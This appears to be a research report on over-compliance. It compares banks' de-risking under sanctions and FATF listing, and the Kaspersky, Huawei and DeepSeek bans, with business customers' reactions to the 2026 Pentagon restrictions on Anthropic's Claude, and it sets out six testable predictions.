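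The assumptions are much harder to test for correspondent banking. A bank's own files might show whether it judged each customer separately or dropped a whole group, but outside researchers seldom see those files. They know that a relationship ended and have to infer the reason from where and when it ended.

These studies can't provide a reliable spillover ratio, which is the business lost outside a restriction's legal scope divided by the business the restriction bars. The German and Russian data combine lawful and forbidden business in one total. In Choke Point, no law barred any of the lending, so there is nothing to divide by.

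## Does caution end when the rule is clarified or lifted?

A government that wants firms to resume lawful business can spell out what it allows, promise not to punish firms that resume, or punish firms that refuse. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, has mostly spelled out what it allows.

OFAC's main tool is the general licence, which lets anyone carry out a type of transaction that sanctions would otherwise forbid. A specific licence covers one applicant. Humanitarian exemptions similarly protect trade in food, medicine and aid. These all lower a firm's risk of a penalty, but the firm may still misread a licence or worry that officials will revoke it. Published guidance and "road shows", in which officials visit banks to explain the rules, make it easier to learn what is allowed.

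In a comfort letter, officials assure one firm that a transaction is lawful and that they will not pursue the firm if something goes wrong. Smith and Poplin, who advise companies on sanctions, write that companies ask for these letters more than for anything else. OFAC has resisted giving formal assurances, although no statute forbids them. An order against dropping lawful customers, by contrast, leaves the risk of serving a customer unchanged and adds a penalty for turning the customer away.

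Suppose a bank earns $20,000 a year from handling an aid group's payments to a country under sanctions. The checks cost $15,000, and the bank sees a one in 10,000 chance of a $100 million fine, which adds an expected cost of $10,000. The bank would lose $5,000 a year on average, so it refuses the payments. A comfort letter that removed all risk of a fine would turn the loss into a $5,000 profit. But even with the letter, the bank would lose $7,000 a year on a smaller aid group that brings in only $8,000. To get the bank to accept that group, the government would have to make the checks cheaper, subsidise them, or threaten a penalty for refusal of more than $7,000 a year.

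William Reinsch of CSIS recalls that when he ran a trade association, one member had a stack of OFAC licences for humanitarian trade with Iran but found it harder and harder to get bank financing. The banks thought sorting permitted transactions from forbidden ones was too much work for the money. This is one trader's experience, but it shows why a licence may not be enough when a second firm has to take part.

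Some exemptions even made the checks more burdensome. According to Smith and Poplin, American efforts to encourage humanitarian trade with Iran led aid organisations to collect Iranian customers' identities and account balances, as well as written commitments from distributors. Technology companies faced less paperwork, but several still denied Iranians free online services that a general licence explicitly allowed. Some wanted more specific guidance on what the licence covered.

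### European banks and Iran

When the nuclear deal with Iran (the JCPOA) took effect in January 2016, the European Union lifted its main economic sanctions and the United States suspended its nuclear-related secondary sanctions on foreign firms. Other American sanctions stayed, and foreign banks could still be penalised for dealing with companies linked to the Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests.

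In May 2016, Secretary of State John Kerry went to London to reassure European banks. He told reporters that the banks were "absolutely free to open accounts for Iran" as long as they avoided parties still under sanctions (The Iran Primer, *Kerry*, 2016). Two days later he met executives from nine banks and promised that normal checks on customers would be enough. Standard Chartered and Société Générale said afterwards that they had no plans to return. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, who had once been in charge of US sanctions, wrote that his bank would do no new business involving Iran because Washington offered no assurance about how regulators and prosecutors would later judge it.

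Kerry did not control the officials whom the banks feared. A commentary from the think tank CFR quotes Adam Szubin, who enforced sanctions at the Treasury, warning that most dollar transactions with Iran were still illegal and that "you better be careful". The banks wanted a watertight guarantee that the Justice Department would not penalise them, which Kerry could not or would not obtain, according to a press commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Banks cannot invest in Iran without US guarantees*. American prosecutors had also conditionally suspended charges against Standard Chartered, Deutsche Bank and HSBC under agreements with the banks.

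The banks also could not count on the relief to last. Congress had not repealed the sanctions laws, so President Obama had to renew waivers every 90 to 180 days. One banking source asked "What if Trump wins?" in a Reuters report that Marin Consult reposted.

Trade recovered much better than banking did. The table combines figures from BICC's *Iran Trade Statistics*, the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune and the European Commission. The figures come from different sources and aren't adjusted for inflation, so small differences mean little.

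| Year | EU goods exports to Iran | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | €10.5 billion | Before the toughest EU sanctions |
| 2013 | €5.4 billion | Sanctions in force |
| 2015 | €6.5 billion | Last year before relief |
| 2016 | €8.2 billion | First year of relief |
| 2017 | €10.4 billion | Second year of relief |
| 2025 | €3.0 billion | Seven years after the US left the deal |

Al-Monitor (2017) reported that European imports from Iran rose even faster, by about 345 percent in 2016 to €5.5 billion, mostly because oil shipments resumed. Siemens, Peugeot and Renault were among the manufacturers that announced new business in Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Doing Business with Iran*, while major banks stayed cautious.

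By 2017, European exporters were selling about as much to Iran as before the toughest sanctions, presumably with the help of smaller banks that had less to lose in America. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) describes the deal's benefits to Iran as limited because many foreign companies and banks hesitated. That fits the large banks but doesn't fit the export figures well. Still, exports might have grown further with the large banks' help, and trade figures leave out investment, which exposes a company for longer to the risk that sanctions return.

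President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Other disputes and sanctions since then have also kept trade down, so the 2025 figure does not measure the effect of his decision alone. Still, the bankers who had worried about the election were right, and their decision to turn down lawful business in 2016 looked prudent two years later.

### Afghanistan and Syria

The United States had long sanctioned the Taliban, but not Afghanistan as a country, when the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021 and began running the government. OFAC had never defined exactly who counted as the Taliban, and it normally treats property as off limits if a sanctioned party has a majority interest in it. A bank's lawyers could therefore reasonably worry that paying a state hospital's bill was illegal.

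Banks started treating the whole country as if it were under sanctions. Hoye (2024), in *OFAC, Famine, and the Sanctioning of Afghanistan*, stresses that they did this immediately and without any instruction from OFAC. The country came close to famine within weeks. OFAC tried to reopen the flow of money in stages:

- In early September it told companies including Western Union and MoneyGram that they could keep handling personal remittances.
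- On 24 September it issued general licences for humanitarian work and for exports of food and medicine.
- On 22 December it added more licences and stated that no sanctions generally prohibited sending goods or money to Afghanistan.
- In February 2022 it issued a much broader licence, which covered dealings with Afghanistan's governing institutions, and told banks that they could help to sustain services such as health and education.

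OFAC took six months to fully answer a question that banks had faced on the first day, and it was still issuing guidance later in 2022. The repeated guidance suggests that officials thought their earlier attempts had fallen short. It does not show how much money got through, and even payment data would be hard to interpret because the United States and its allies had also frozen $9 billion of Afghan assets.

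Hoye argues that OFAC benefits from ambiguity, because firms that cannot tell where the limit is will police themselves. He calls the Afghan sanctions a "catastrophic policy success", meaning they were a disaster as foreign policy but showed how thoroughly OFAC had trained the financial industry. OFAC's clarifications are some evidence against the idea that it wanted this result. They are easier to reconcile with his broader claim, since after twenty years of regulation firms may have had habits that a few letters could not undo.

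In Syria, the United States went further and removed most of the rules. OFAC issued a broad general licence in May 2025, and President Trump ended the main sanctions programme from 1 July. But the Caesar Act, a 2019 law that exposed foreign firms to sanctions for significant dealings with Syria, remained law until Congress repealed it that December. Until then, the administration could suspend it for only 180 days at a time. For several months, a bank considering Syria therefore had the same reason to wait as a bank considering Iran in 2016. These dates show when the business became legal but not when banks resumed it, and in Iran's case trade and banking recovered at very different speeds.

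### Leaving the grey list

The FATF's grey list names countries that have promised to fix weak controls on money laundering. Listing does not restrict any transaction, so it is a fairly clean test of whether caution ends when its official cause does.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, compared money flows in the same country shortly before and after it joined the FATF list. Banking inflows fell by about 1.25 percent of quarterly GDP, and capital inflows by about 1.4 percent. When they randomly reassigned the listing dates to other FATF meetings 500 times, the estimated effects were close to zero. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows came back.

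The shortfall is notable because countries leave the list by correcting the weaknesses that put them on it, so banks should have less to worry about. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that banks are slow to rebuild correspondent relationships because doing so has a fixed cost. They infer this from the pattern of flows and did not observe the banks' decisions. Their comparison covers only about a year before and after a country's removal, so it would miss a slower recovery.

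Extra checks can also outlast a listing because other governments have copied it into their own rules. South Africa left the FATF's list in October 2025, but Baker McKenzie (2025) told clients that foreign firms often base their extra checks on high-risk lists kept by their own governments, which update them on their own timetables. South African companies could therefore face the old checks for a while. The law firm expected payments to become faster and cheaper over time, but it also expected South African supervisors to continue the increased inspections and penalties that the listing had prompted.

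### Why caution outlasts the rule

South African law allowed simpler identity checks for a basic bank account aimed at people on low incomes, but banks kept the stricter checks. In 2011, researchers asked the banks' compliance officers why. De Koker and Casanovas (2024) summarise the answers in *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* and argue that the same reasons help to explain why banks drop customers.

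Officers said in interviews that some banks would have had to change their core computer systems to relax their checks, which was expensive and could take years. They also expected the law to become stricter again, so a bank that relaxed its checks might have to pay for two changes. Many banks found a single strict procedure easier to manage than one that left decisions to counter staff, and managers worried about penalties and their own careers. The officers had some reason to present caution as good judgement, but the interviews show that a bank can keep its old checks without believing that the law still requires them.

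The career motive is particularly hard for a government to remove. If a compliance officer reopens an account that turns out to belong to a money launderer, people will know whom to blame, but the officer is unlikely to get much credit for an account that makes a modest profit. De Koker and Casanovas add that supervisors rarely examined banks' reasons for refusing a customer, so refusal seemed safe. In October 2014 the FATF publicly warned banks against "the wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer". De Koker and Casanovas think the warning had little effect because authorities kept imposing huge fines.

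Closing a relationship also makes it harder to resume. For the bank that could earn $5,000 a year from the larger aid group once it had a comfort letter, the letter would be reason enough to keep an open account. But if the bank had already closed the account, it might have to spend $20,000 on new background checks, training and software before it earned anything. It would need four years of uninterrupted relief to recover that money, even ignoring interest. If it sees a one in three chance each year that the government will reverse course, it can expect only about three years of relief, so the account stays closed. If it sees a one in ten chance, it can expect about ten years, and reopening makes sense.

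An assurance can achieve much more before firms leave a vendor than after. When Anthropic's withdrawn models came back in July 2026, for instance, customers had had little time to dismantle anything, so they could return with little effort.

### Making refusal costly

Licences and letters make it safer for a bank to serve a customer, but the bank still faces no penalty for refusing one. The US Treasury's de-risking strategy of April 2023 left this incentive mostly unchanged. The Treasury identified profitability as the main reason banks dropped customers, and recommended clearer and more consistent supervision. De Koker and Casanovas point out that it did not adopt a right to a bank account, although an American regulator had raised a similar idea in 2021. Clearer supervision may make checks cheaper, but a bank that still loses money on a customer has no reason to keep that customer.

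President Trump tried a more forceful approach in August 2025 with an executive order on fair banking. He told regulators to stop criticising banks over possible damage to their reputations, and to look for banks that had turned customers away because of their politics, religion or lawful business. Regulators could fine the banks they found. In October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the FDIC proposed a rule to carry out the change on reputation. In December the OCC reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023.

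The OCC's finding covers what banks did before the order, so it doesn't show whether any customers got their accounts back. To find out, researchers would have to compare accounts opened and closed in the affected industries with those in other industries, before and after August 2025, much as earlier research did for Operation Choke Point. The order also relies on the same fear of regulators that drove Choke Point, this time to discourage banks from dropping customers, so a bank could end up worrying about a fine whether it keeps a customer or drops it.

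### Can a credible promise restore business?

European banks stayed out of Iran despite Kerry's assurances. They had asked the Justice Department for a credible promise and never received one, so their caution does not prove that such a promise would have failed.

*How trade sanctions affect bilateral trade while they are in force* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that business can return. It uses trade data from 1950 to 2019 for 795 pairs of countries in which one imposed a complete trade ban on the other and later lifted it. Trade fell by just under 60 percent while the sanctions were in force. It returned to its earlier level, and sometimes exceeded it, after sanctions of up to six years, but tended to stay lower after longer ones, perhaps because business relationships had weakened and supply chains had moved elsewhere. Iran's trade with Europe fits this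 pattern, since the toughest EU sanctions had lasted only about four years.

These were legal bans, so most firms that stopped trading were obeying the law, and lifting a ban removes their reason for stopping. A firm that over-complied, however, had already decided that legal permission was not enough. Exporters may recover faster than banks because a new seller can replace one that left, while few banks offer correspondent accounts. Longer sanctions may also accompany worse political disputes, which could reduce trade on their own. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that firms never come back.

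Treasury officials seem to have had some success in easing banks' caution about Russia in 2022. The US government had banned "new investment" there in the spring but did not explain the term until 6 June. Officials later met banks' compliance teams to tell them which industries and transactions were still allowed. By November, wheat exports were close to normal and food prices were at a nine-month low. Smith and Poplin credit the meetings with part of this, though Smith used to run such meetings himself, and wheat exports also depend on the harvest.

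The Treasury could not promise that the rest of the government would agree with its position. In September 2022, members of Congress berated executives of JPMorgan Chase and Citibank for doing business with Russian oil and gas companies, even though sanctions allowed it and Treasury officials had urged the banks to continue.

Defence contractors that used Claude received an even weaker assurance in March 2026, when the government's lawyers stopped defending Hegseth's commercial ban but opposed a court order against it. Judge Lin's injunction came closer to a credible promise because officials had to obey it while it was in force.

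## What do these findings predict for AI customers far from defence?

Most of the evidence on over-compliance comes from banks deciding whether to keep a customer. A supermarket chain deciding whether to keep Claude is itself the customer, and nobody expects it to police Anthropic. The bank studies therefore need some adjustment before they are much use for predicting what such a firm will do.

| Point of comparison | Bank and its customer | Distant firm and its AI vendor | Effect on over-compliance by the AI customer |
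|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the penalty | Fines, up to $8.9 billion for BNP Paribas | None under the present restrictions | Much less likely |
| Profit at stake | Fees from one account, often small | The vendor's advantage over the next best one | More likely for light users, less likely for heavy ones |
| Cost of switching | Falls mostly on the customer that loses its account | Falls on the firm itself | Less likely if the model is built into a product |
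| Visibility from outside | Supervisors can inspect payment records | Outsiders seldom know which model a firm uses | Less likely, unless a customer asks |
| Quality of substitutes | The bank does not need one | Rivals come close for many tasks | More likely |

The lack of a penalty matters most for these customers, but it also means that small costs can decide what they do. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a corporate card company that can see what its business clients pay for. In October, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the typical firm in the top 1 percent spent $10,200. At those monthly rates, a company of 200 people would spend about $39,000 or $24.5 million a year.

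Suppose all of that money goes to Anthropic, Claude is worth twice its price, and the best rival offers 95 percent of the value for the same price. Dropping Claude would then cost the median company about $3,900 a year and the heavy user about $2.4 million. If answering customers' questions about Claude takes $5,000 of staff time a year, the median company should switch even though nobody has threatened it, while the heavy user should keep Claude and answer the questions.

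Kharazian also finds that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the OpenAI and Anthropic revenue in Ramp's data. Anthropic could therefore lose thousands of light users with little effect on its revenue, while losing a few heavy users could reduce revenue substantially and barely change the customer count.

Many firms already have a substitute under contract. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, 16 percent of businesses were paying both OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2026, up from 8 percent a year earlier. Kharazian's October figures imply that the share had reached at least 28.6 percent, because 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, but only 56.8 percent paid for any AI. Ramp's clients are not a random sample of American businesses, but Okta, which makes workplace sign-in software, also found that most of its customers used more than one AI platform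 in June.

A company that pays two vendors can't necessarily replace one with the other. Ramp points out that engineers may prefer one model while the sales team uses another. Ramp generally describes switching as easy, but Marshall found that 36 percent of companies that replaced a model in a working system needed more than a month of extra engineering. Both accounts can be right if they describe different uses. An employee can change chatbots in an afternoon, but an insurer that processes claims with Claude has to test the replacement on claims.

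Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a firm uses Claude. The Next Web's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026) reported that defence contractors would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but this would not apply to a supermarket with no Pentagon work. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 US securities filings between 1 January and 17 July 2026 that named Anthropic, though a filing may name it as an investment or a competitor, and one company can make several filings.

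Kharazian wrote in Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, "does the same tasks more cheaply". For contracts, the chief executive of Spellbook presumably would not have considered OpenAI's models an equal substitute, having thought Claude was probably the best model for legal work. OpenAI also announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic, so a nervous customer could choose a vendor that the Pentagon had just accepted.

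### Kaspersky

On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal agencies to find any software from Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company, within 30 days and to start removing it within 90. Pullen (2017) reported in *Trump Administration Bans Federal Agencies From Using Russian-Owned Kaspersky Software* that the department was worried about "ties between certain Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence". The order covered agencies and the contractors working inside their computer systems. Shops could still sell the software, and households could still use it.

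Three large retailers stopped selling it anyway:

- Best Buy withdrew on 8 September, five days before the order. Fortune's *Best Buy Drops This Popular Antivirus Software Because of Russia Hacking Fears* (2017) cites a source who said the retailer had "too many unanswered questions".
- Office Depot followed on 14 September, the day after the order, according to Fox Business' *The Latest*.
- Staples removed the software from more than 1,200 stores on 12 October, The Washington Times (2017) reported.

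The order can't have caused Best Buy's decision. The government had already taken Kaspersky off its lists of approved vendors in July, so Best Buy may have been responding to that, or to the same suspicions the government had.

Kaspersky's US retail sales fell 37 percent from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2017 and 61 percent in the fourth, while sales to businesses fell 33 and 45 percent, according to figures SecureWorld (2018) took from the company's court filing. Kaspersky had reason to stress its losses because it was asking a judge to suspend the ban, as Nextgov's *Kaspersky Seeks Immediate Halt to Federal Government Ban* (2018) explains. A year later, when the company had reason to play down its losses, Kaspersky Lab (2019) still announced a 25 percent fall in North American sales for 2018. Its worldwide revenue rose 4 percent, so the decline was largely regional.

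These figures allow a rough spillover ratio, which the banking studies could not provide. In its *Complaint* (2017), Kaspersky Lab valued all active federal licences at less than $54,000, or 0.03 percent of its annual US sales, which puts those sales at about $180 million. If they fell by a quarter, Kaspersky lost about $45 million of business that the order did not forbid, more than 800 times the value of the business it did forbid. CyberScoop found about $157,000 in federal contracts over two years in a government database, which would lower the ratio to a little under 600.

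The ratio doesn't show how much of the loss the order caused. News reports after the ban suggested that hackers might have used Kaspersky's software to steal tools from the National Security Agency, which would have alarmed households even without the DHS order. But officials did not discourage the wider reaction. When asked how consumers should learn about the risk, Christopher Krebs, a senior DHS official, called the order "a fairly strong signal".

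### Huawei and ZTE

Section 889 of a defence policy law passed in August 2018 restricts contractors much more than the designation of Anthropic does. Since August 2019 it has barred agencies from buying certain equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Since 13 August 2020 it has also barred agencies from contracting with any company that uses such equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even outside its federal work.

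Comparing how many contractors dropped Huawei with how many dropped Claude would be misleading, because the Huawei ban extends to a contractor's civilian business, while the surviving designation affecting Claude covers only the Department's information systems. A clothing company that sells uniforms to the Army is obeying the law if it removes a Huawei network from a warehouse for civilian orders to keep its Army contract, but it is over-complying if it stops using Claude to write advertisements for the same civilian business. The ban on using Huawei equipment applies to the company that signs the federal contract and does not pass to its subcontractors, so a subcontractor that removes its own Huawei equipment to satisfy a customer may be over-complying too.

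Some companies backed away from Huawei before Congress had passed any restrictions. AT&T abandoned a plan to sell a Huawei phone in January 2018, and Best Buy stopped ordering Huawei phones that March. Best Buy is the better example of a firm far from defence, because AT&T had large federal contracts to protect.

Many small rural phone companies, by contrast, kept the Huawei and ZTE equipment in their networks. It had been cheap to buy but was expensive to replace. Congress set aside $1.9 billion for replacements in December 2020. The Federal Communications Commission later put the eligible costs at roughly $5 billion, and Congress added about $3 billion in 2024. A retailer can stop ordering a phone at little cost, but a rural carrier has to rebuild its network while customers are using it.

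### DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. The US Navy warned its personnel against using DeepSeek within days, Texas banned it from state government devices on 31 January, and New York did the same on 10 February. None of these measures applied to private employers.

Employers moved just as fast. At the end of January, Bloomberg reported on customers of two security companies, Armis and Netskope. About 70 percent of Armis's customers had asked to block DeepSeek, and 52 percent of Netskope's were blocking its site altogether. Companies that pay for such services are probably more cautious than most. It is also hard to attribute the blocks to the state bans, since many of the blocks came first. Employers had their own reason to block the app, which sent whatever their staff typed to servers in China.

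Microsoft distinguished between DeepSeek's app and its R1 model. It began offering R1 through its own cloud service on 29 January 2025, but its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May that Microsoft did not let employees use the app. Anyone can download R1 and run it without sending data to DeepSeek, so Microsoft could judge the app and the model separately instead of de-risking by avoiding both.

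American companies still make little use of models like R1. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that only 3.6 percent of businesses paid for the platforms Ramp uses to track open models in August 2026. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* suggests that talk of Chinese models' growth among businesses may be exaggerated. Lasting caution could explain the low use, but so could a preference for American models.

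Caution about Anthropic will probably spread less than caution about Kaspersky, Huawei and DeepSeek did. Officials warned that those three companies might expose users to a foreign government, and a household or a supermarket could reasonably share that fear. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on military use, which don't affect a supermarket. Under Secretary Michael also worried that Anthropic might alter Claude or make it stop working, but a supermarket runs the same risk with most of the software it rents.

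### Six predictions

The predictions below concern customers' reactions to the Pentagon dispute. The June shutdown is a poor test of them because Anthropic made the decision for everyone.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactions weaken with legal distance but do not reach zero | High that they do not reach zero; moderate that they weaken | Firms with no federal business leave as often as defence contractors, or no more often than they would have without the dispute |
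| 2. Closely regulated firms react more than others at the same distance | Low to moderate | Banks and hospitals keep Claude as often as less regulated firms that use it equally heavily |
| 3. New deals suffer before existing ones | Fairly high for large projects; low for monthly subscriptions | Cancellations rise while new contracts hold steady |
| 4. Hedges such as exit rights are commoner than departures | High | Of the customers that changed anything because of the dispute, more left than added a backup or an exit right |
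| 5. A strong product lead limits losses | Moderate | Customers leave as often where Claude is clearly best as where rivals match it |
| 6. Caution outlasts clarification | Low to moderate | Distant customers that paused in March 2026 were buying normally again within a few months of the injunction |

**Legal distance.** Findley and colleagues' emails support only half of prediction 1. After the invasion of Ukraine, caution spread to firms outside the law, as predicted, but it was hardly weaker there. There are still two reasons to expect it to weaken. German banks' foreign affiliates often lent more where enforcement was looser, and a supermarket has less reason to be cautious because it has no defence contract to lose.

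Testing this requires a baseline cancellation rate, because customers regularly leave AI vendors. Ramp found in January that about 4 percent of businesses cancelled with Anthropic each month, and OpenAI's rate was nearly identical. If that continued, about 39 percent of customers would leave within a year without any restriction. Of 1,000 customers far from defence, about 40 would leave in an ordinary month. If 50 left in March, the dispute might explain the extra ten, but so could chance. A few stories of supermarkets dropping Claude would therefore be very weak evidence that caution had spread to them.

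**Regulated firms.** Operation Choke Point showed that banks will drop lawful customers when their regulators seem to want it, and the South African interviews showed that compliance officers have personal reasons to be careful. Prediction 2 applies both findings to banks, insurers and hospitals choosing software. It may fail because the Pentagon does not supervise hospitals or insurers, whereas Choke Point's banks heard from their own supervisors. It may also fail because strict internal controls slow the replacement of a vendor, since a bank that took months to approve Claude would need to approve its replacement as well.

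**New deals.** Prediction 3 follows from Bernanke's argument that firms delay commitments they cannot undo. It should hold for a retailer about to rebuild its ordering system around Claude, but not for an office that can cancel its subscriptions next month and so has no reason to wait. Huawei fits the prediction well, but Kaspersky does not. Kaspersky's losses from product returns in late 2017 were nearly 24 times those of a year earlier, so existing customers were leaving too. In 2018 its sales of new digital licences in North America rose by 8 percent while its total sales there fell, though some buyers may have gone online after shops stopped stocking it. Antivirus software is cheap and easy to replace, which makes it more like the office subscription than the ordering system.

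**Hedges.** A right to leave a vendor costs much less than leaving, and the legal technology vendors chose the cheaper option in March. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its share-sale prospectus that customers may delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protections. A prospectus has to list what could go wrong, so the warning is not evidence that customers had done these things.

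Most of the growth in the number of firms paying two vendors probably doesn't support prediction 4. Ramp's January figures imply that about 41 percent of the businesses paying either OpenAI or Anthropic paid both, and Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) put the share at 52 percent in May. According to Ramp's January analysis, the overlap had grown because OpenAI's customers were adding Claude. A company that did so in March was taking on the restricted vendor, so it was probably not trying to protect itself from the restriction. Contract terms would be better evidence, as would Anthropic's existing customers adding a second vendor, though outages and price changes would also give those customers reasons to add one.

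**Product lead.** Prediction 5 rests on Verdier's comparison of benefits and penalties, since a better product raises the benefit of staying. Kaspersky is an awkward case here too, because its sales collapsed even though, by its own account, it came first in 55 of the 78 independent tests and reviews it entered in 2016. Good test results may have mattered little to buyers who suspected the software of spying on them, and rival products were probably good enough for most households. Claude's lead should protect Anthropic better, provided customers trust the product and the lead is large in the work they need done. A growing market makes this hard to check, because new customers attracted by a better model can hide the loss of old ones.

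Prediction 6, that caution persists after a restriction is eased, rests mainly on the incomplete recovery of countries that left the FATF's grey list. AI customers may return more readily than banks did, since many need only renew a subscription and new models give them a reason to reconsider every few months. The Kaspersky case cannot test this prediction because the US government widened its restrictions instead of easing them. From 30 September 2024, the company could no longer update its antivirus software for American users, as IBM explains.

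Customers may also be right to stay careful. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors measures like the June export controls could return. A defence contractor that still avoided Claude in November might have been obeying the designation, which remained in force, so the fairest test is among firms with no federal business.

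## What did customers actually do in 2026?

Most of the evidence about individual customers comes from sworn statements that three Anthropic executives gave the California court on 9 March, ten days after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. The executives wanted the court to suspend the restrictions, so they had reason to pick their worst cases. The best evidence about customers as a whole is Ramp's payment data, which shows the share of businesses paying Anthropic rising by more than 25 percentage points between January and October, though Ramp changed its method during that period.

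### The executives' examples

Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, described what particular customers did. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, Anthropic had expected more than $100 million of business from the FDA project in which its partner replaced Claude. Another customer paused a $15 million contract. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract and said it was unwilling to commit to more because of the "situation" with the Pentagon. The dispute also disrupted talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million in total. Wired's report on the filings describes $80 million in deals with two financial firms that wanted a right to leave their contracts, and those deals may be part of the $180 million. A grocery chain also cancelled a meeting.

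The $15 million and $50 million figures in press reports probably refer to two separate deals, since one customer paused a contract and the other paused talks about one. The $15 million figure comes from Smith's sworn statement. At a hearing the next day, Michael Mongan, a lawyer for Anthropic, told Judge Lin that a financial services company had paused negotiations over a $50 million contract, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Mongan also mentioned a pharmaceutical company that had asked to shorten its contract by ten months.

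| Customer | What it did | Kind of reaction | Legal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner on the FDA project | Moved the project to a competing model | Exit from one project | Other federal contractor |
| Financial services company | Paused talks on a $50 million contract | Pause | Not stated |
| Unnamed customer | Paused a $15 million contract | Pause | Not stated |
| Two financial firms | Sought exit rights on deals worth $80 million | Hedge | Not stated |
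| Pharmaceutical company | Asked for a contract ten months shorter | Hedge | Not stated |
| Financial technology company | Cut a contract from $10 million to $5 million | Partial exit | Not stated |
| Grocery chain | Cancelled a meeting | Pause | Probably no federal contracts |

The last column is the weak point because these customers may have had ties to the federal government. A bank may run payment cards for federal employees, and a drug company may sell to veterans' hospitals. The grocery chain comes closest to the supermarket with no federal business, though even a grocer needs federal approval to accept food stamps.

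Only the FDA partner in the table had replaced Claude, and only for one project. If a large private customer had left altogether, Anthropic's lawyers would surely have mentioned it. But ten days is a short time to replace a model, so some customers on the list may already have been preparing to leave.

The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces much of a statement in which Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated how much revenue was at risk. If customers stopped using Claude in their work for the Department but kept using it elsewhere, Anthropic could lose hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue. If many of them decided that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their government contracts, the loss could reach multiple billions. Rao's team had adjusted the larger figure for how likely each customer was to reach that decision.

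These estimates imply a very rough spillover ratio. If the narrow reading would cost Anthropic $500 million and the total loss would be $3 billion, then $2.5 billion of the loss would fall outside the restriction's legal scope, five times as much as inside it. The lowest ratio that fits Rao's wording is about 1, with nearly $1 billion of a $2 billion total loss inside the scope. Kaspersky's ratio was in the hundreds, mainly because it had almost no federal business to lose. Rao was also making a forecast, while Kaspersky's sales had already fallen.

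Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's public sector business, expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million in yearly revenue from existing and anticipated contracts with the Department. He called the effect on private customers "real but incalculable", which perhaps describes the evidence in March more fairly than Rao's estimate in the billions.

Rao also described how caution may have spread without any contract clause or questionnaire. A major investor told him that the Department had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude, and that those companies were now worried. This account is second-hand, and Rao did not say whether the companies had defence contracts. If they did not, officials were approaching firms that the restrictions did not cover, and those firms had a better reason for caution than a misreading of the law.

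Anthropic gave its customers a more reassuring account. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation "plainly" applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department. Four days later, the company told the court that it could lose billions. The two statements can both be true if customers over-comply, but Anthropic also had reason to reassure customers and to emphasize its potential losses in court.

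### Contractors, cloud companies and agencies

Defence contractors had the most to lose. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that, before the injunction, contractors whose government work used Claude began to assess their reliance on Anthropic, in many cases looking to end it. Trade associations of government contractors described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some of their members faced re-engineering products to keep their Pentagon contracts.

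Much of this was compliance with Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which stood until 26 March, rather than over-compliance. A contractor went beyond the statutes only if it also gave up uses unrelated to defence, and neither the court nor the trade associations counted those uses separately.

Microsoft sells a lot of software to the Pentagon, but it took Anthropic's side in court. Bloomberg reported that it asked Judge Lin to block the government's moves temporarily, saying they could delay all of the Department's ongoing IT purchases. Microsoft warned that removing Anthropic's software would be expensive and that some suppliers might find no substitute. It owned stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it was not neutral. Still, its brief is evidence that fear of reprisal does not silence every contractor, though the Pentagon would presumably find Microsoft harder to replace than a small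 engineering firm.

Google and Amazon, which have both invested in Anthropic, were less direct. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the D.C. Circuit docket lists no brief from either company in its own name in March. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed one in their personal capacities, and four technology trade associations, including one that has Google and Amazon as members (CCIA), filed another. A supplier worried about its own contracts might prefer to object through a trade association instead of signing its own name, but big companies also routinely take part in cases this way.

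Federal agencies were also customers and moved fastest. On the day of Trump's post, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise the model. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems. These agencies were carrying out a presidential order, so their departures are not evidence about caution among firms.

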